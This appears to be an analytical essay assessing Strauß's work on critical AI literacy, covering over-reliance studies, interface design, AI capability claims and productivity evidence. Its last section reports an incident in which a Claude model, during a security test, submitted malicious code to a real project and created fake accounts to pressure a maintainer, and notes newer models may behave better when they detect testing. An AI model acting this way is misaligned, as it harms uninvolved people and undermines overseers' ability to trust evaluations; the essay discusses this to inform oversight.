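People who know a lot about AI may also trust themselves too much when they use it. Fernandes and colleagues investigated this in an article that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites under a title beginning "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people of all skill levels overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and that those with more AI literacy did so the most.

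This is a serious problem for Strauß because his framework depends on users noticing that something could be wrong. A person who feels sure they used the chatbot well has little reason to check again. *CAIL* says awareness of a problem grows with knowledge, but here the people who knew more tended to have less doubt.

But the finding is a correlation, so it does not show that a course on AI would make anyone overconfident. Confident people may simply be more interested in AI. The way researchers measure literacy matters too. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. Their scores were almost unrelated to how well they did on the tasks. To find out whether a course has worked, an employer should therefore give employees some faulty results and see what they do, because asking how competent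 they feel may reveal very little.

### Knowing about AI, knowing the subject and having time to check

Debates about AI literacy often conflate knowledge of AI, knowledge of the subject, and the time and duty to check, which help people in different ways. An employee who knows about AI understands that a chatbot can invent a court case. Knowing the law helps the employee notice that the case is unlikely to exist, and having the time and a duty to check leads them to look it up.

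Puppart and Aru tested knowledge about AI almost on its own, and it did not reduce over-reliance. The physicians in Pakistan had both AI training and medical knowledge, yet bad advice was still associated with worse diagnoses. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, which is short for a difficult case but not rushed. Their mistakes could not harm a real patient, so the trial may underestimate how carefully they would check advice in a hospital. It may also overestimate their care, because a hospital has interruptions and a queue.

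In the experiment with the usually wrong model, accuracy rose from 9 to 16 per cent when the researchers paid participants for correct answers, The Next Web reports. The added motivation recovered only seven of the 18 percentage points that separated them from people without AI. A duty to check may have similar limits if the person has no good way of finding the error.

None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so Strauß's point about time pressure remains plausible but untested for language models. The experiments give some support to his emphasis on skills, provided people have practised them. The results are least favourable for general awareness of the kind a leaflet can teach.

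An employer could give staff a clear text about how chatbots work and record that everyone has read it. That might count as support for AI literacy under Article 4, the EU's weakened literacy duty, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect that staff would catch more errors.

### Changing the screen or the order of work

A firm or developer can change how people encounter the AI's advice instead of changing what they know. One option is to have the system explain itself, which would fit Strauß's concern about opacity. But explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance, according to the research that *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews. They can even make it worse, as in an experiment cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), where explanations increased people's trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike.

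Sources did better in that experiment, encouraging people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraging them from accepting incorrect ones. This makes sense because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, whereas a source lets the reader check the answer against something the model did not write. When the chatbot got the notice period in the employee's contract wrong, an explanation of how it arrived at three months would probably have sounded reasonable, but a link to the clause would have let the employee see within seconds that the period is two months.

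The result supports one part of what Strauß calls transparency, the ability to check an output, which seems to help people. It casts doubt on another part, an account of how the system produced the output, which may only reassure them. The result also suggests that opacity is not the main cause of over-reliance, because explanations should have helped more if it were.

AI systems can also express uncertainty. People are less likely to over-rely on a wrong answer that begins with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the wording. This is useful only if the hedged answers are the ones more likely to be wrong. A chatbot that hedges every answer gives users only a general warning, which doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

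In Strauß's diagram, a usable system, one that is easy to operate and read, lowers the risk. But *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially when they are novices. A very smooth interface may therefore stop people from noticing mistakes, even though a clumsy one can cause them. Developers who want people to check may have to make their products slightly less pleasant to use.

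To reduce over-reliance, researchers have tried workflow changes such as delaying the AI's recommendation or asking people to make their own decision before they see it. A recruiter could rank the applicants first, compare the list with the software's, and reread the applications where the two disagree. But the recruiter would then have done the whole job by hand, so the firm would save no time. It might reasonably do this for one vacancy in ten, as a test of the software.

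Such methods suit decisions with a right and a wrong answer, and researchers have mostly tested them on those. They suit writing less well, because people want to work without interruption and there may be no single correct text. *Framing an AI with Values* tries a gentler approach, telling people about values the AI may have before they write with it. People relied on the AI less as a result, but that is only an improvement if they reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones.

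These experiments do not compare training directly with interface changes, so they can't show which works better. Interface changes have a practical advantage because they reach every user at the moment of decision, including those who skipped the course or have forgotten it. A developer can add links to sources for millions of people at once, but an accountancy office that gets its AI through an office program can't add them itself. Strauß found that people took the least care with this kind of use.

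Such an office still has some control over its training and its rules. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling people in simple terms how well a system performs, because a benchmark score of 85 per cent means little to most of them. An office could also collect its own examples. If staff practised on 20 AI-written summaries of real contracts, five of them with known mistakes, they would learn which mistakes the software makes in their own work, and the office would find out how many of the five they missed.

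## Was Strauß right about what AI can do, and about fears of it?

Strauß wants employees to judge what a system can do before they rely on it, so his advice depends on whether his own view of AI is realistic. People who follow him will trust AI too much if he overrates it, and if he underrates it they will ignore good advice from it, as students in the quiz study often did. His main claims about AI's abilities date from 2018 and 2024, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

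### Statistics and old myths

In 2018 deep learning was new to the public, which knew it mainly for beating the world's best Go players. *From Big Data to Deep Learning* describes deep learning as "basically high-performance statistics and probability computation". The essential models behind it went back to the 1950s, including the perceptron, a simple learning system that Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. Strauß argued that faster computers had made these methods far more powerful, but they still only calculated probabilities within a simplified model of the world. He saw "a thin line" between deep learning and automated trial and error.

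"Statistics" still fits, since a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. Strauß's "trial and error" is less accurate. Someone adjusting a machine with a million dials by trial and error would turn one dial, check whether the machine's answers improved, and try the next. Backpropagation, the usual training method for deep networks, calculates from the machine's mistakes which way to turn all the dials at once. "Trial and error" better describes reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards.

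A larger problem is that Strauß infers what AI cannot do from how it works. He concluded that deep learning suits computable tasks such as chess, but not necessarily real situations. In his view, it also has "natural limits" that adding layers to a network cannot extend. He cited three fatal accidents involving self-driving cars, including one in which the autopilot failed to recognise a trailer. Every model leaves something out, but only tests can show how much a system can do despite the gaps. Human drivers also have an incomplete picture of the road, and most of them still drive well enough.

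Strauß also criticised the idea of strong AI, meaning a machine with the general intelligence of a human adult. He linked it to old stories such as the Golem and *Frankenstein*, and to the "Turk", a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Some AI pioneers, including Marvin Minsky, had promised immortality by copying brains into computers. Strauß thought these ideas rested on the mistaken belief that thinking means following formal rules.

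Strauß was right to separate the promise of immortality from the technology. His argument about formal rules is weaker, because he took it from critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus, who mainly attacked an older kind of AI that used handwritten rules. Deep learning succeeded partly because nobody had to write the rules. Strauß could reply that a network is still a formal procedure, since it only does arithmetic. That may matter for whether a machine can think, but he quotes Alan Turing's view that this question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A hospital can test whether a program diagnoses patients correctly without deciding whether the program thinks.

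### Routine work, complex work and new knowledge

In *CAIL*, Strauß made the more practical claim that AI suits routine tasks better than complex ones. A task is routine if it follows a known path that somebody can describe formally, and complex if no path is laid down in advance. In medicine, he expected AI to help with clearly defined jobs such as marking a tumour on a scan, but less with complex diagnostic problems.

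Microsoft AI reported strong evidence against this in October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The system's lead was larger on the harder cases, the opposite of what Strauß's rule implies.

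The physicians were generalists, and a real hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists. Simulated patients also have known diagnoses and do not forget to mention symptoms. These limits make it hard to say how much the system would help on a ward, but the results still count against the claim that AI is mainly for routine tasks.

The results also affect Strauß's advice for when a doctor and a system disagree. He passes on a recommendation from the 2020 skin cancer study that doctors should always trust their own judgement more than the AI's. Among 100 patients like Microsoft's emergency cases, physicians who did this would diagnose about 47 correctly, while the system would diagnose about 80 correctly. Good doctors might beat both figures by working out when to overrule the system, but a rule that they should always overrule it would harm patients. Critical AI literacy therefore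 has to include knowing when the machine is probably right.

Strauß's claim about routine work can be defended, since he said it held "at least currently". But he also described a paradox, arguing that if a firm could fully automate knowledge work, that work would become routine and would no longer be knowledge work. By this reasoning, AI can never do knowledge work, because any task it masters stops counting as knowledge work, so the argument doesn't help an employer decide whether to buy a system.

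His claim about new knowledge has the same weakness. *CAIL* says that AI can combine and present existing information but never produce knowledge. Strauß borrows a definition of knowledge as information combined with experience, context, interpretation and reflection. Since he thinks AI has no experience and cannot reflect, his conclusion follows from the definition, whatever AI discovers. The same report mentions that researchers used AI to find new protein structures, work that led to a Nobel Prize, and to locate unknown Nazca geoglyphs, which are huge ancient drawings on the ground in Peru.

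Mathematics offers a clearer test. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, published in November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

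The determinant and the permanent look almost equally easy to compute for a small grid, but the determinant is far easier for a large one. Written out in full, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products for a 20-by-20 grid. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

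With these proofs, AI has produced new knowledge in the ordinary sense of the words, and people who use it at work should expect that it sometimes can. Strauß could say that the proofs are only information until a person understands them, but that person then learns something nobody knew before. He could also say that the proofs combine existing definitions and results, but proofs by human mathematicians do this too.

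Strauß's claim that AI cannot guarantee correct results without additional measures still holds in this example. Both proofs come with such a measure, a version for the proof-checking program Lean, which checks that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they care about, but this is much less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

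Whether a result is easy to check is a better guide to when to use AI than whether the task is routine. Strauß comes close to this point when he notes that a designer can see at once whether an AI-generated image works, while a text needs careful proofreading. Summarising a contract is routine, but a reader can easily miss a wrong notice period in the summary. A program can check the proof that VP ≠ VNP, even though finding it was far from routine. A firm that followed Strauß's rule about routine work might use AI for contracts but not for problems where its mistakes would be easier to catch.

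### What an organisation gains

Strauß is more convincing about what happens after a system produces its output. In *CAIL*, he distinguishes what an application can do in a single step from how well a firm can fit it into its work. In software development, for example, he argues that AI helps programmers write pieces of code faster but adds checking and correction, so quality falls if the firm ignores this extra work.

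Two studies from 2026 test different parts of this argument. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This counts against his prediction of falling quality, although a constant share of a larger number of changes still means more mistakes. A team that used to reverse three changes in 100 would now reverse six in 200, and would have twice as many changes to review. Reversals also show only the faults that somebody noticed and considered serious enough to undo. Developers told to produce more may split their work into smaller pull requests, which would increase the count without producing more software.

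The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

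The two findings are consistent because a pull request comes early in the process and a release comes late. In between, people have to review the changes, test the product and decide what customers need, so speeding up one step moves the delay to the next. Strauß's emphasis on the whole process explains this better than a measure of how quickly a model writes code.

Still, 30 per cent more releases would be a large gain for most firms. Strauß goes too far when he concludes that AI cannot relieve people of work but only change it. Some of the extra coding may also have improved existing products without adding to the number of releases, or may bring benefits later.

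He also made AI's spread through Austrian firms look weaker than it was. The share of firms using AI rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024, but the share using it for process automation or decision support fell from 32 to 24 per cent. Strauß read the second pair of figures as a decline in use, but they must be percentages of the firms that used AI, since only 20 per cent of all firms used it for anything in 2024. Out of every 1,000 firms, the number using AI for these purposes rose by more than a third, from about 35 in 2023 to about 48 in 2024.

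### Hopes and fears

Strauß doubted AI's abilities but did not dismiss its dangers. In *From Big Data to Deep Learning* (2018), he answered the objection that people overestimate the threats to humanity by saying it was difficult to imagine how people could control machines that improve themselves. In *Deep Automation Bias* (2021), he warned that without action AI could become "one of the most severe technological threats to society ever", and said it was not enough to assume that people exaggerate the potential harm.

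This answer fits awkwardly with his remarks about statistics. A system that only calculates may still be impossible to control, so the fact that it does not think like a person is no reason to feel safe. Strauß can consistently hold both views, but a reader who remembers only the remarks about statistics could feel safer than they should.

The danger he described at greatest length in 2018 was more gradual. Organisations might reshape people's lives and work into forms that machines can process, so that intuition and creativity count for less because they are hard to measure. In 2024 he illustrated this worry with invented examples, such as a graphic designer who only produces AI-generated images and doctors who only correct AI-generated diagnoses. Either could happen without anyone misunderstanding AI, since a manager could know exactly what the software does and still make the job duller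 to save money.

*CAIL* also describes a polarised debate about AI. Technology companies heavily promote the promise of productivity and innovation. Strauß mentions a *Time* article in which a co-founder of DeepMind, Google's AI company, presented the AI revolution as an unstoppable wave. He contrasts this with well-known entrepreneurs' warnings that AI endangers all of humanity. He thinks huge expectations and widespread anxiety together make it harder to deal with AI realistically. In the firms he studied, employers tended to believe the promises, while employees tended to worry about the consequences.

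Strauß explicitly leaves open how realistic the hopes and dangers are. Later in the report, he examines many of the hopes in detail and finds them exaggerated, but he does not do the same for the fears. His list of common dangers includes job losses, discrimination, surveillance and privacy violations, but not the warnings about humanity's future. He says these warnings attract a lot of attention but gives no reason to think they are wrong.

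The workers in Strauß's account were often worried about real problems. He came closest to calling a fear misplaced when he discussed job losses. He considered that fear reasonable but did not expect immediate losses, because studies up to 2023 had found stable employment, with slightly slower growth. This was a judgement about timing, based on systems much weaker than those of late 2026. He largely confirmed employees' fear of surveillance, reporting that hidden monitoring was already a problem in transport logistics and delivery services.

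After the report, Strauß continued to speak about AI, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences lists four of his talks from April and May 2025. They include one in Linz on how intelligent "artificial" is and one in Graz on critical AI literacy and the future of knowledge work. The titles suggest that he was still mainly interested in how people understand and use AI, rather than in catastrophic risk or agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

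### Harm without a trusting user

Agents raise a problem for Strauß's approach because they can do harm before anyone has a result to interpret. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted.

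The maintainer was not using the model and had not decided to trust it, so a course on automation bias for the model's users would not have protected them. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, attacks did not become less frequent, so the model did not simply lack information about its target. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

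Strauß could reply that people still made the decisions that allowed this to happen. According to Anthropic's October 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. People who deploy an agent need to know what it might do under those conditions, and that its answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of how it will act. Strauß wants people to notice this kind of mismatch between expectation and behaviour.

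This reply is good but incomplete. His model also covers the incident, because he treats loss of control as a danger separate from blind trust. But his four questions mostly help people assess a system's results, such as a score or a diagnosis. A recruiter can reject a bad shortlist, whereas somebody who reviews an agent's work at the end of the day may find that it has already contacted a stranger or changed a file. The important decisions come earlier, when the operator chooses which accounts, files and networks the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

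The institute's follow-up tests also show a problem with the regular reviews that Strauß recommends. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they detect a test. A reviewer who compares contract summaries with the originals can usually assume that the software works the same way on other days. That assumption needs evidence if the model can detect a review, and an ordinary employer has little chance of obtaining it. Employers therefore depend on developers and public institutes for much of what they need to know about an agent. They can still restrict its access themselves, which limits the damage even if everyone has misjudged how it will behave.
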